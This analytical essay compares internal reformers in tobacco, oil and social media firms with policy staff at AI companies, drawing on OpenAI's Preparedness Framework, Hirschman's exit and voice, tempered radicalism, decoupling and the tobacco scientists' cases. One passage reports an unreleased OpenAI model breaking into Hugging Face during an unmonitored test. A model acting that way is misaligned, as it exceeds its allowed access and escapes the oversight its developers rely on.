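# Internal Reformers in Tobacco, Fossil Fuel and Social Media Firms as Precedent for AI Policy Staff

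## Who internal reformers are and what AI policy staff do

An internal reformer is an employee who stays in a firm partly to reduce the harm its products do. Some tobacco company scientists fit that description from the 1950s on. So did some climate researchers at oil companies, some corporate sustainability officers, and many Facebook employees who worked against fake accounts and election manipulation. People who worry about artificial intelligence now take jobs at the companies that build it, often hoping to reduce its harm. They may make those companies safer, or they may mainly make them look safer.

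The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours answers "it's complicated" in its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* It thinks a job at a frontier AI company (a firm that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models) is the most useful thing some people could do. But it also thinks that some of these jobs "might also be extremely harmful", and that holding one can make it harder to think objectively about the risks. Much depends on which job it is and what the person in it can get done.

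### What policy staff do

Policy staff are the employees of AI companies who write safety frameworks and safety reports, deal with governments, or shape the firm's position on laws. They work in several departments and have many titles. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, advertised for a *Product Policy Manager, Frontier Risk* to assess product launches for safety risks and work with other teams to get mitigations in place. Another Anthropic job involves linking the company's teams with government safety institutes and outside evaluators. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, advertised for a *Model Policy Manager* to join a team that sets rules and tests for how models handle subjects such as catastrophic risk, mental health and the safety of teenagers.

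A safety framework is a company's written statement of which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical, and the drafter must word them so that a tester can apply them. For instance, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them with no human help. If a model reaches Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

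That wording mattered about sixteen months later, when OpenAI paused work on a model called Astra after finding that it might meet the threshold, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards as a result. A few lines of policy drafting therefore constrained a flagship product, but it is unclear how firmly, because in August OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the framework, which it said no longer fitted the systems it was building.

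The second task is reporting. When OpenAI releases an important model, it publishes a "system card", which is usually dozens of pages long. The card covers how the company trained the model, which safety tests it ran, how capable the model proved in areas such as biology and cyberattacks, its safeguards and the remaining risk. *OpenAI安全团队持续地震！负责人离职，三名员工因泄密被开* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, compares the card to the nutrition label on a food packet, which few people read but which has to be there. The same article credits David Robinson as the main drafter of the 2025 framework. He wrote the reports for 12 launches in his three and a half years at the company, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

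A report writer mostly explains other people's decisions. Under the framework, the published material includes OpenAI's reasons for releasing the model, and the company may redact or summarise that material. The writer may still have some indirect power, since managers will find it harder to skip a test if they have promised to publish the result.

AI policy staff also work out the company's positions on legislation, write them down, and defend them to legislators. For example, every American AI company has to decide whether it wants Congress to preempt the states, that is, to pass a federal law that cancels state laws on the same subject. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that Congress should not preempt state law unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals, and that states should keep their powers over matters outside the federal law's safety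 functions, such as child safety. Without that condition on the federal law's strength, the document would be an argument for preemption. OpenAI (2026) published a comparable agenda in June, with positions on frontier model safety, young users, jobs and energy.

### Reformers, cover and veto points

Not all policy staff are reformers. A lobbyist who is happy to argue whatever the company wants, for example, is not one. Management scholars distinguish reformers by their purpose. Heucher, Alt and colleagues (2024), reviewing five strands of research, write about "insider social change agents", people who work within their organisations for changes that address outside social concerns and have purposes distinct from the organisation's core strategy. Alt (2024), in *Driving change from within*, lists other names for them, including tempered radicals, social intrapreneurs, champions and simply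 reformers. The conference paper *Defining occupational activism in an era of corporate social responsibility* warns against stretching such concepts to cover any job related to social change.

That warning is harder to follow at AI companies than at most others. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and Anthropic gives safety as its purpose, so on paper a safety employee at either is doing the firm's core work. Whether such an employee counts as an internal reformer therefore has to depend on what they are trying to change and whether the firm would have changed it anyway.

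A reformer's position also determines what they have to bargain with. A company scientist finds out how harmful the product is and may know more than anyone outside, but the employer owns the findings. A responsibility or sustainability officer writes the pledges and annual reports and talks to critics, usually without running any of the operations that cause the harm. A product safety engineer, such as a Facebook employee who changes how the site ranks posts, can alter the product itself, and so is the first to clash with colleagues whose targets are growth and use. A policy adviser produces advice. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, called its executives and board "the audience of my advice" in a departure statement quoted in Obsolete's *End of an Era*.

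AI policy staff don't fit neatly into any one of these roles. A person who drafts a framework is closest to the policy adviser. A system card writer resembles a sustainability officer, since both compile public accounts of other departments' work.

All of them rely on access. Faunalytics' *Insider Activism*, a summary of research for animal advocates, explains that insiders know how the organisation works and whom to persuade, but can't easily use outside campaigners' disruptive tactics without risking dismissal or a lawsuit. A firm can also constrain a group of employee activists by funding it on the condition that it stays within limits the firm accepts. Stoeber's *Cultivating dispersed collectivity* describes the same mixture of inside knowledge and constraint.

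Cover is the credibility a firm gains from employing well-meaning staff, whether or not it acts on their advice. In mid-2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a team whose job was to keep AI from disempowering or wiping out humanity. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got only about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. If that is right, OpenAI got public credit for the full fifth as soon as it announced the pledge, partly because of the researchers' reputations. This can happen even if everyone on the team acts in good faith. The problem is uncomfortable for people thinking of joining because sincere and able staff provide better cover than cynics do.

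A veto point is a person or team able to stop a reformer's proposal. Most companies don't disclose theirs, but OpenAI described some of its own in an appendix to the framework. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each covered model. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend better ones. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", according to the framework. A board committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board itself can reverse a decision.

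A safety employee at OpenAI who wants a launch delayed therefore has to persuade the chief executive or the board. The advisory group can help, but it can't delay the launch itself. Any employee may also report a suspected breach of the framework and ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. These rights let employees learn about a decision and speak up about it (what the economist Albert Hirschman called voice, as opposed to exit), but the chief executive or the board still makes it.

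### Four questions for any case

A tobacco laboratory in the 1960s and an AI company in 2026 don't look much alike. Four questions make them comparable:

1. What did the reformers want?
2. Who could refuse them?
3. What changed?
4. What outside pressure was acting on the firm at the time?

Without the first, any change can be counted as a success, even one that nobody inside the firm asked for. The second identifies the veto points. The third is about practice, because a new department or a published pledge matters little until the product, the budget or the firm's conduct towards lawmakers also changes.

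People most often leave out the fourth. Constantin reports that since August 2026 OpenAI has required close monitoring of its most capable models during training, which takes roughly 20 percent more computing. The requirement followed an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test that nobody was monitoring. Safety staff ask for this sort of measure and may well have had the design ready, but the timing suggests that the break-in got it approved.

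Pressure from competitors can also work against reformers. The framework allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stays more protective than the competitor. A reformer could cite those conditions to defend existing safeguards, but an executive in a hurry could cite the same clause to justify loosening them.

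### What the evidence leaves out

Most of what outsiders know about life inside these firms comes from lawsuits and leaks. Courts forced tobacco companies to hand over millions of internal papers, and a departing employee copied the Facebook documents. Because lawyers look for evidence of wrongdoing and people leak because something has gone wrong, the record over-represents failures and scandals.

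The distortion can be large. Suppose reformers at a firm made 100 proposals and the firm accepted half. Suppose too that half of the refusals eventually became public, through litigation or the press, but only a tenth of the acceptances did. An outsider would see 25 refusals and 5 acceptances and conclude that the firm accepted one proposal in six, when it had accepted half. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any of these industries.

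Quiet successes are also poorly documented for other reasons. The most common tactics of inside activists are undramatic, such as talking with colleagues or posting on a company forum, and Faunalytics notes that their effect is hard to measure. Successes often stay within the organisation, according to the University of Groningen's *Catalyzing Change from Within*, a summary of the Heucher review. If an engineer's early objection stops a product from shipping, there may be no record of it.

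Some successes are reported, often by people with a reason to report them, such as companies advertising their own improvements. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* credits OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities with winning "meaningful clarifications and commitments". This is a real example of successful internal reform, but it comes from a page written to convince such employees that they have influence worth using.

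Resignations are easier to see than quiet successes, but it is easy to infer too much from them. Robinson left OpenAI in October 2026, writing that the company "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed", according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI answered that it was tightening security and working more with outside testers. The researcher J. Nathan Matias, who knows Robinson and thinks him unusually pragmatic, took the departure as a sign that the problem was "too endemic to solve from the inside" (Matias, 2026). The departure is evidence of what Robinson had come to believe, but much weaker evidence of what he had achieved in the years before. Brundage's exit in 2024 is even harder to interpret. He wrote that he had done much of what he set out to do at OpenAI, while a commentator quoted by Obsolete inferred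 that the executives hadn't been listening, and both could be true.

No archive can show what the same firm would have done without its reformers. If Robinson had turned the job down, OpenAI would presumably have hired someone else to write the framework. His effect is the difference between his draft and the one that person would have written, which might be one well-placed threshold or very little.

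Two substitutes are available, but both are poor. One is to compare a firm before and after it loses a safety team, but firms tend to break up teams when other things are changing too, and even the basic facts may be in dispute. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists. The other is to compare firms that employ many reformers with firms that employ few. But a company may hire reformers because it was already cautious or because critics were putting it under heavy pressure, and these two motives bias the comparison in opposite directions.

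A paper trail is better than either. It includes a memo with the proposal, a reply from someone who could refuse it, and dates to compare with outside events. Tobacco companies, oil companies and Facebook have left some trails like this, but AI companies have so far left only fragments.

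## Theories of dissent inside organisations

Albert Hirschman got the idea for *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) from the Nigerian railways, which ran badly even though lorries competed with them for long-distance freight. Hirschman thought this competition had reduced the pressure on the railways to improve, because the shippers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries instead of complaining. The managers lost their harshest critics and, because public money made up the lost revenue, hardly felt the financial loss.

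### Exit, voice and loyalty

Hirschman called leaving "exit", whether a customer changes brand or an employee resigns. "Voice" is any attempt to change an organisation instead of leaving it, from a quiet word with the boss to a public campaign.

When employees see their firm getting worse, those who object can leave at once or stay and argue. Arguing takes effort and may fail, so it makes sense only for someone who has a fair chance of winning or nowhere better to go. The option to leave gives each complaint more force, because managers who ignore it may lose the employee. But it also makes complaints rarer, because people who can easily leave have less reason to argue, and those who object most tend to leave first.

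Loyalty, the attachment that makes a person delay leaving, keeps critics inside an organisation long enough to argue. But if managers are sure that a loyal employee will never leave, they can safely ignore that employee's complaints.

All this assumes that managers want to keep people. Levine, in *Albert O. Hirschman on exit, voice, and loyalty*, objects that many bureaucrats would rather they left, since this reduces the workload and "the most troublesome individuals depart". He also notes that a manager can count departures without learning why people left. Levine had public services such as schools in mind, but his objection applies at least as well to an employee whose job is to raise problems. *Listen Closely*, a Public Books retrospective written fifty years after Hirschman's book, says Hirschman was also optimistic in assuming that governments and firms would heed what they heard.

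Psychologists have tested parts of the model on employees. Caryl Rusbult and colleagues ran three studies of how people respond to problems at work for *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect* (1988). People with good alternatives elsewhere were more likely to leave, but also more likely to speak up. However, when Ethan Burris, James Detert and Dan Chiaburu surveyed 499 managers in the restaurant industry for *Quitting Before Leaving* (2008), they found that those who had already detached themselves from their employer spoke up less. Neither paper set out to measure whether employers changed anything when people spoke up.

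### Staying to prevent something worse

Hirschman saw that people can't escape some harms by leaving the organisation that causes them, as a customer can by giving up a bad product. Economists call such a harm a public evil, because it reaches people whether or not they belong to the organisation. An official who resigns over a war, for example, still lives in the country that is fighting it. Members who think the organisation will behave even worse without them therefore have a reason to stay, however bad it already is.

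The argument for staying inside an organisation to restrain it gets stronger as the organisation does more harm, because there is more for an insider to possibly prevent. Someone who thinks this way may therefore never reach the point of leaving. Hirschman still took the argument seriously. He thought a dangerous government might need some "spinelessness" among its more enlightened officials, so that a few would still be in place when a crisis came. He also saw that the argument allows an opportunist to feel public-spirited. The alternative was to resign in protest and fight from outside, which few American officials did over Vietnam.

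Hirschman drew on the account of James Thomson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) described what he called the domestication of dissenters. When George Ball, the Undersecretary of State, began to voice doubts about the war, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate. They asked him to speak from time to time, and he did, but the escalation went ahead. Thomson assumed that Ball felt he had fought for the right side and that the others felt they had given his view a full hearing. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

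Hirschman argued that colleagues can easily discount an objection they have learned to expect. A dissenter who has settled into a place on the team has also given up the threat to resign, which is the strongest form of pressure available.

Thomson called the pressure to keep quiet the "effectiveness" trap. Officials gave way on one issue to have influence over later ones, and they could always find a reason to do so again. The government also used doubters to deal with critics, because officials thought a doubter could best soothe other doubters. One senior colleague spent three quarters of his working days on public relations about Vietnam, including meetings with delegations of Quakers, clergymen and academics. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and lost a fight to put a question mark after the title. The government was using its doubters' sincerity to defend the policy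 they doubted, which makes this an unusually clear case of cover.

Thomson was describing his own former workplace and couldn't know what would have happened without Ball, though he conceded that matters might have got worse faster. Experimental results are also mixed. Charles Schwenk's *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990) pooled earlier studies and found that using a devil's advocate led to better decisions than relying on an expert's advice alone. But *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, found that people who really disagreed prompted more original thinking than people playing the part. Ball really disagreed, but his colleagues came to treat him as if he were playing a part.

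### Tempered radicals

Many reformers neither resign nor confront anyone. *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change* (Meyerson and Scully, 1995) called such people tempered radicals. They are committed both to their organisation and to a cause that is "possibly at odds with the dominant culture" there. The article drew on interviews, conversations, personal reflections and archival reports. For a later book, Meyerson interviewed 182 people in three companies and 56 other professionals who called themselves change agents, according to *The Tempered Radicals* (Meyerson, 2004).

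Their main tactic is the small win, which the organisational theorist Karl Weick defined as a completed change of moderate importance. One employee persuaded her company to put recycling bins under people's desks, set its computers to shut down automatically and buy fair-trade coffee. None of these changes mattered much alone, but Meyerson argues that a series of small wins attracts allies and makes people less resistant to the next proposal. Small wins also let a reformer find out how much change the organisation will tolerate without risking much.

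Another tactic is to put the cause in business terms. In the late 1990s Barbara Waugh, a manager at Hewlett-Packard, was planning an internal conference on environmental sustainability when the company cancelled all conferences to save money. Some of her speakers came from important customers, so she renamed the event a "customer visit", removed the posters that called it a conference, and told employees they could all come. About 150 people attended in September 1998. By 2004 Hewlett-Packard had a sustainability network of about 500 employees and gave preference to suppliers with sound environmental practices.

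Waugh's other, harder campaign was for benefits for the partners of gay employees, which Hewlett-Packard's executives had decided not to offer. Waugh collected employees' accounts of how the decision and other treatment had affected their work, and turned them into a 25-minute play. Staff performed it 60 times in six months, while a chorus read out the names of competitors that already offered the benefits. The company reversed its decision. The play was both a moral appeal and a warning about competitors, and it is hard to say which persuaded the executives.

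Other companies' decisions clearly affected employees' chances of winning a change. Forrest Briscoe and Sean Safford's *The Nixon-in-China Effect* (2008) tracked the spread of partner benefits through the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, from 1990 to 2005. Companies prone to activism tended to adopt the benefits early. The benefits became mainstream after companies known for resisting activists had also adopted them. An employee making the same case equally well would therefore have had better odds in some years than in others.

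The advice to use business arguments may also be too simple. *The Money or the Morals?* (Mayer et al., 2019) found that moral language could work better than economic language when employees tied it to their organisation's own values.

Putting a cause in business terms helps most when the cause also serves the business. Rick Fox, who managed operations on a Shell oil platform in the Gulf of Mexico, got the platform's leaders to adopt five goals, including "Respect and protect the environment" and "Every drop of oil as fast as possible". When an onshore gas store needed repairs in 2001, the crew shut down the platform and did its repairs at the same time. They avoided burning off gas and still met their production target. This was a real improvement, but the same repair schedule served both goals, so the case doesn't show what Fox could have done if protecting the environment had meant producing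 less oil.

Glessmer (2025) writes in *Currently reading Meyerson & Scully (1995)*, her notes on the original article, that people on both sides may take tempered radicals for hypocrites, and that many tempered radicals feel more isolated as they rise. She adds that those who take only the opportunities that come up may lose sight of the larger problem. In *Tempered Radicalism*, a short summary for CGO Insights, Meyerson and Scully warn that people who are uncomfortable with the ambivalence may escape it by leaving or assimilating. A firm can therefore co-opt a reformer without anyone planning it.

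The usual advice to internal reformers is to find allies. Meyerson recommends looking for them outside the company as well as inside, and quotes one interviewee who said, "You can't keep sane on your own." Faunalytics describes a more deliberate approach, in which outside campaigners cultivate insiders or have one of their own members take a job at the firm. Trade unions widely use the second tactic, which is known as "salting".

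Meyerson's published cases are mostly successes, so it is uncertain how far any of this works. Her article for the *Harvard Business Review* describes a bank executive who hired minority candidates whenever he could and asked each of them to do the same. By the time he retired, more than 3,500 women and members of minorities had joined the bank. But his career lasted 30 years, and changes in the law and the labour market presumably accounted for some of those hires.

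### Decoupling

A reformer can persuade an organisation to adopt a policy without changing what it does. *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, explains how this happens. Outsiders such as regulators, funders and professional bodies expect a respectable organisation to have certain departments and procedures. The organisation adopts them because looking respectable brings money and protection, whether or not they help with the work. They often get in the way, so managers keep them separate from the daily work by leaving goals vague, avoiding close inspection of results and trusting everyone to act in good faith.

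Meyer and Rowan used the term "decoupling" for when an organisation keeps a formal policy or department for outsiders to see while daily practice goes on unaffected. This can happen without anyone lying, and the person in charge of the policy may believe in it completely.

This makes one of Meyerson's success stories look less certain. David Welton (a pseudonym), an employee of a large Swiss bank, spent a year persuading his fellow management trainees to back a social audit of the bank. The executives approved it and let him help lead a task force to begin it. Meyerson treats the approval as Welton's accomplishment, but Meyer and Rowan would have asked whether the bank then changed how it lent, hired or bought.

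In *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994), James Westphal and Edward Zajac found widespread decoupling in two decades of data on 570 of the largest US corporations. Many companies adopted plans to tie the chief executive's pay to long-term results, then made little or no use of them. In *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (1998), they found that investors responded well to the announcement of such plans even when the company didn't carry them out.

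But some new departments do change practice. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, 2006) combined federal data on the staff of 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of their diversity programmes. Diversity training did little to bring women and black employees into management. Making a person or committee responsible for the result worked better, and also made the other programmes more effective. A good first check of whether a department exists only for show is whether someone is responsible for the outcome.

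### What happens to people who speak up

Voice also depends on the consequences for the speaker. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17 percent of them to light. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties.

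Surveys of US federal employees give a much lower figure. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears those employees' appeals, reported in *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) on surveys from 1992 and 2010. In both, about a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report of wrongdoing said they had suffered reprisals or threats. The gap is unsurprising because Dyck and colleagues looked only at scandals large enough to become public, whereas the surveys also covered smaller complaints, and federal staff have more job protection than most. The lower figure is probably a better guide to what follows an ordinary complaint, though both figures rely on complainants' own accounts.

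Rewards also seem to matter. In health care, where fraud often means cheating the government, US law lets a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in that industry and 14 percent in others. The industries differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that some employees elsewhere know about frauds and can't afford to report them.

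### An adviser proposes a delay

Suppose a policy adviser asks a company to delay a product for three months so that engineers can fix a safety problem, and that the delay would cost $10 million. The chief executive thinks the fix would save $6 million in accidents and bad publicity, so the company ships the product on time.

Suppose that losing the adviser would cost another $8 million, because colleagues would also leave and customers would ask questions. If the adviser is certain to resign over a refusal, refusing costs 6 + 8 = $14 million, and the chief executive should agree to the delay. If the chance of resignation is only 10 percent, refusing costs 6 + 0.8 = $6.8 million, and the chief executive should ship on schedule. The adviser gets the delay only if the chief executive thinks the chance of resignation is above 50 percent.

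This is Hirschman's argument about leverage. An adviser who can't leave, perhaps because of a visa or a mortgage, can argue only from the $6 million. One who can leave very easily may have taken another job before the problem came up. And if Levine is right that managers are often glad to see troublesome people go, the $8 million becomes a saving and threatening to leave backfires.

Domestication lowers the $6 million value that the chief executive places on the fix. If the adviser has asked for a delay before every launch, the chief executive learns little about this product from the latest request and may value the fix at only $1 million. Refusing would then cost only $9 million, even if the adviser were certain to resign. Each refusal the adviser tolerates also makes the next threat to leave less believable.

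A tempered radical would try to reduce the $10 million instead. The adviser might suggest releasing the product to a few customers first, which would cost $4 million and bring $5 million of the benefit. The adviser might also find a large customer willing to ask for this limited release. This approach can work even for an adviser who is unable to leave, but it fails if no cheaper version would fix the problem.

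Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts that a company will offer a launch review committee with no power over launch dates. The company has more reason to offer one to an adviser who might leave, since a resignation would embarrass it in front of outsiders. An adviser who can't leave will probably get a committee only if regulators or customers already expect one. The product ships on time in both cases, so an adviser with a strong threat to resign would do better to use it to seek a delay rather than a review process.

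### What would count against each theory

Hirschman argued that employees have more leverage when they can easily leave. This would be doubtful if employees whom rivals were eager to hire won concessions no more often than similar employees with no other job options. He also argued that easy exit drains a firm of critics, which would be wrong if the critics with the best alternatives were usually the last to leave.

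Meeting records would count against the domestication theory if they showed that official devil's advocates changed decisions about as often as people nobody expected to object. Tempered radicalism would be undermined by firms where reformers won small changes for years, then lost as soon as a proposal threatened revenue. Interviews with successful reformers can't show how common such firms are, so a fair test would have to choose its cases before anyone knew how they would end.

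Decoupling is the hardest of these theories to test, because a supporter can call every failed policy decoupled and every successful one an exception. A fair test has to name in advance the practice that the policy should change. Meyer and Rowan would be wrong about the effects of outside pressure if companies that adopted a policy under such pressure changed that practice as much as companies that adopted it unprompted.

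## Tobacco company scientists, 1953–1998

In 1953 the cancer researcher Ernest Wynder and his colleagues reported that mice whose backs they had painted with cigarette tar had grown tumours. The American tobacco companies replied the next year with an advertisement, the "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". In it they said they believed their products were not injurious to health, and promised to pay for research into the question.

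Some tobacco company scientists were already worried. *Pure Smoke* (Givelber, 2005), a law professor's study of the industry's internal papers, cites evidence that chemists at Brown and Williamson had partly isolated a known carcinogen from tobacco smoke by 1952. At the time, the only published report of that carcinogen in smoke was an unconfirmed one from 1939, and the next didn't appear until 1954. By the 1960s, scientists at British American Tobacco had concluded that nicotine was addictive, and company-sponsored tests had shown that parts of the smoke caused cancer in animals. The companies were still saying publicly in 1999 that the harm was unproven, although some of their scientists privately disagreed, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2024).

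The scientists hoped to make a safer cigarette by identifying the compounds in smoke that caused cancer and removing them. This was a reasonable thing to try in 1955, but it proved very difficult because the burning itself produces many of the carcinogens.

### Liggett's XA cigarette

James Mold joined Liggett & Myers that year to identify the compounds that gave mice cancer. The industry was publicly belittling Wynder's experiment, but Liggett had secretly hired the consultants Arthur D. Little to repeat it, and they got the same result. Over the next two decades Liggett spent more than $15 million and tested more than 200 additives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trial May Shed Light On Demise Of 'Safer' Cigarette* (1998). The best combination was magnesium nitrate with a trace of palladium, a metal used in catalytic converters. It destroyed a whole group of carcinogens and reduced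 tumours in the mouse tests by up to 100 percent.

Mold had a good business case too. Liggett had once sold more than a fifth of the country's cigarettes but now sold less than 3 percent. Its managers thought the new cigarette, code-named XA, could quickly win another 2 percent of the market. They bought so much palladium that, during a strike, drums of it ended up in the basement of the company's patent lawyer, J. Bowen Ross.

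Joseph Greer, the general counsel of Liggett's tobacco division, opposed the launch. In a 1977 memo, he pointed out that Liggett had always told courts that the mouse tests meant nothing and would now be selling a cigarette on the basis of those tests. He ordered a lawyer to attend every XA meeting and the law department to collect all the notes, so that Liggett could claim attorney-client privilege (the right to keep legal advice out of court) if anyone asked for them.

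In October 1978 Mold flew to a cancer congress in Buenos Aires to announce his results. Greer called while Mold was preparing for the press conference and told him to cancel it. Lawrence Meyer, an outside lawyer for Liggett and a friend of Greer's, later said Greer feared the publicity would make the project impossible to abandon.

Ross won one argument with Greer, who had told officials to let an XA patent lapse by not paying a small fee. Greer relented when Ross warned him that shareholders might sue over the waste. Keeping the patent may have backfired. Givelber reports that lawyers for a rival, R.J. Reynolds, later concluded that Liggett had cancelled its own product and then used the patent to keep the invention from everyone else.

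According to Meyer, competitors also pressured Greer because a safe cigarette from one company would imply that all the others were unsafe. Mold said Liggett's president had told him of a threat from a Philip Morris executive, which the president denied. Liggett then tried to license the XA to manufacturers in France, Austria, Germany and Russia. None of them wanted it, and Mold thought the obvious reason was that Liggett wasn't selling the cigarette itself.

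Greer's side had some good arguments. The XA did nothing about heart disease or emphysema, the mouse results didn't prove that it would protect human lungs, and the Federal Trade Commission might have objected to any health claim. Mold thought the lawyers were seizing on every problem to kill the project. Liggett never sold the XA, so nobody found out whether it would have saved lives.

### The rats at Philip Morris

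Victor DeNoble, an experimental psychologist, joined Philip Morris in April 1980. He thought the company wanted him "to do something to make the product safer" (*Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D.*). His task was to help find a nicotine substitute that had the same rewarding effect on the brain but did less harm to the heart and blood vessels. Chemists made several hundred variants, an outside consultant screened them for effects on the heart, and DeNoble's laboratory tested those that passed on rats. One, 2'-methylnicotine, looked promising.

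DeNoble and his colleague Paul Mele also had to measure how rewarding nicotine was. They used self-administration, in which an animal presses a lever to give itself a drug through a tube in a vein. If animals press more for the drug than for salt water, the drug is reinforcing, which is one sign that it may be addictive, though not proof. The rats pressed for nicotine at doses close to what a smoker gets from a cigarette. Jack Henningfield, a government addiction researcher, described the same method in testimony published by the U.S. Department of Justice.

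DeNoble wrote up the results in 1983, and Philip Morris forced him to withdraw the paper. He left in April 1984, and the company closed the research group. According to the Deseret News' *Firm Forced Withdrawal of '83 Study on Nicotine*, Henningfield thought the withdrawal had set the field back at least six years. Managers probably didn't think the work was poor, because they had promoted DeNoble in August 1983. They had kept the work secret from the start. Staff brought the rats in at night or early in the morning, and for the first two years DeNoble couldn't discuss the research even at internal research meetings.

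Philip Morris denied in 1994 that it had found nicotine addictive or suppressed the results (Los Angeles Times, 1994). It had a legal reason to keep such results quiet. Tobacco companies defended themselves in court by arguing that smokers had freely chosen to smoke, and evidence of addiction undermined that argument. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* quotes an internal memo from the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, which for this reason called addiction "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have".

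### Jeffrey Wigand at Brown and Williamson

Brown and Williamson hired Jeffrey Wigand, a biochemist, as a vice president of research in 1989 to work on a safer cigarette. He was unsettled to find that the company employed neither a toxicologist nor a physicist, according to *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (Brenner, 1996). Also in 1989, J. Kendrick Wells, one of the company's lawyers, rejected a proposal to market cigarettes with lower "biological activity", the industry's euphemism for causing cancer. Wells wrote that science had not shown that smoking caused disease, so no cigarette could be safer than another.

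The company dropped Wigand's project. He later testified that an executive had worried that opponents could use the research in lawsuits. CBS News reported that executives also feared that selling a safer cigarette would imply the ordinary one was unsafe. Sister companies in England and Canada continued the research, which suggests that the main worry was lawsuits in American courts.

Brown and Williamson fired Wigand in March 1993. A few months later it sued him for telling a colleague about the terms of his departure, and tried to take away his medical benefits. According to Frontline's *Jeffrey Wigand*, he reluctantly settled and signed a lifelong confidentiality agreement.

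### Why the lawyers could refuse

In all three cases the scientists' work threatened the companies' defence in court. If a company had sold a safer cigarette, a sick smoker's lawyer could have argued that this implied ordinary cigarettes were dangerous, and asked why the company hadn't sold the safer one years earlier. DeNoble's findings threatened the argument that smokers were free to stop.

Even doing the research was risky. At a 1966 meeting at American Tobacco, a company attorney warned that if its scientists repeated Wynder's experiment, a jury would take this as an admission that the experiment meant something. In 1970, R.J. Reynolds closed its animal laboratory, known as the "mouse house", and laid off the scientists. One of them blamed the fear of lawsuits, while company officials said an outside body could do the testing more efficiently.

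Companies also had a financial reason for caution. A company would profit only from the new cigarettes it sold, but the admission would apply to every cigarette it had ever sold. This was especially bad for Liggett, which had small sales but as much legal exposure as a much larger company.

Givelber doubts that fear of lawsuits explains everything. The companies also wanted to avoid regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and didn't want to frighten their customers. British companies also denied the link between smoking and disease, although they had much less to fear from lawsuits.

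R.J. Reynolds launched a safer cigarette despite the legal risk. Its chief executive, Gerald Long, championed the product, Premier, which heated tobacco instead of burning it. The company's lawyers prepared an explanation of why it couldn't have made Premier sooner, and told sales staff to talk about "cleaner" smoke and never to call the cigarette safe. Premier went on sale in 1988 and was withdrawn after four months, largely because smokers disliked the taste. Lawyers could therefore block a safer cigarette only as long as the chief executive deferred to them, and Mold and Wigand had no one like Long supporting them.

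### Would a safer cigarette have helped?

The companies said they had lowered tar and nicotine and spent millions on new designs but had failed to find a safer cigarette. Their lawyer David Bernick told a Minnesota jury in 1998 that nobody had shown them a "silver bullet". William Farone, a former director of applied research at Philip Morris, testified that manufacturers should have removed more of the chemicals suspected of causing cancer, a few of which they had known about since the 1950s, according to Convenience Store News' *Scientist Claims Cigarette Makers Avoided Safer Smokes*. The Washington Post Magazine (1999) reported that a Philip Morris lawyer dismissed him as "a typical whistle-blower" with a motive to distort the evidence.

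In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major tobacco companies had deceived the public for 50 years and suppressed research. But she also found that the government had failed to prove that they deliberately chose not to market less hazardous cigarettes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. Kessler was not sympathetic to the industry, so this finding is a serious obstacle to the claim that the lawyers caused many deaths by blocking such products.

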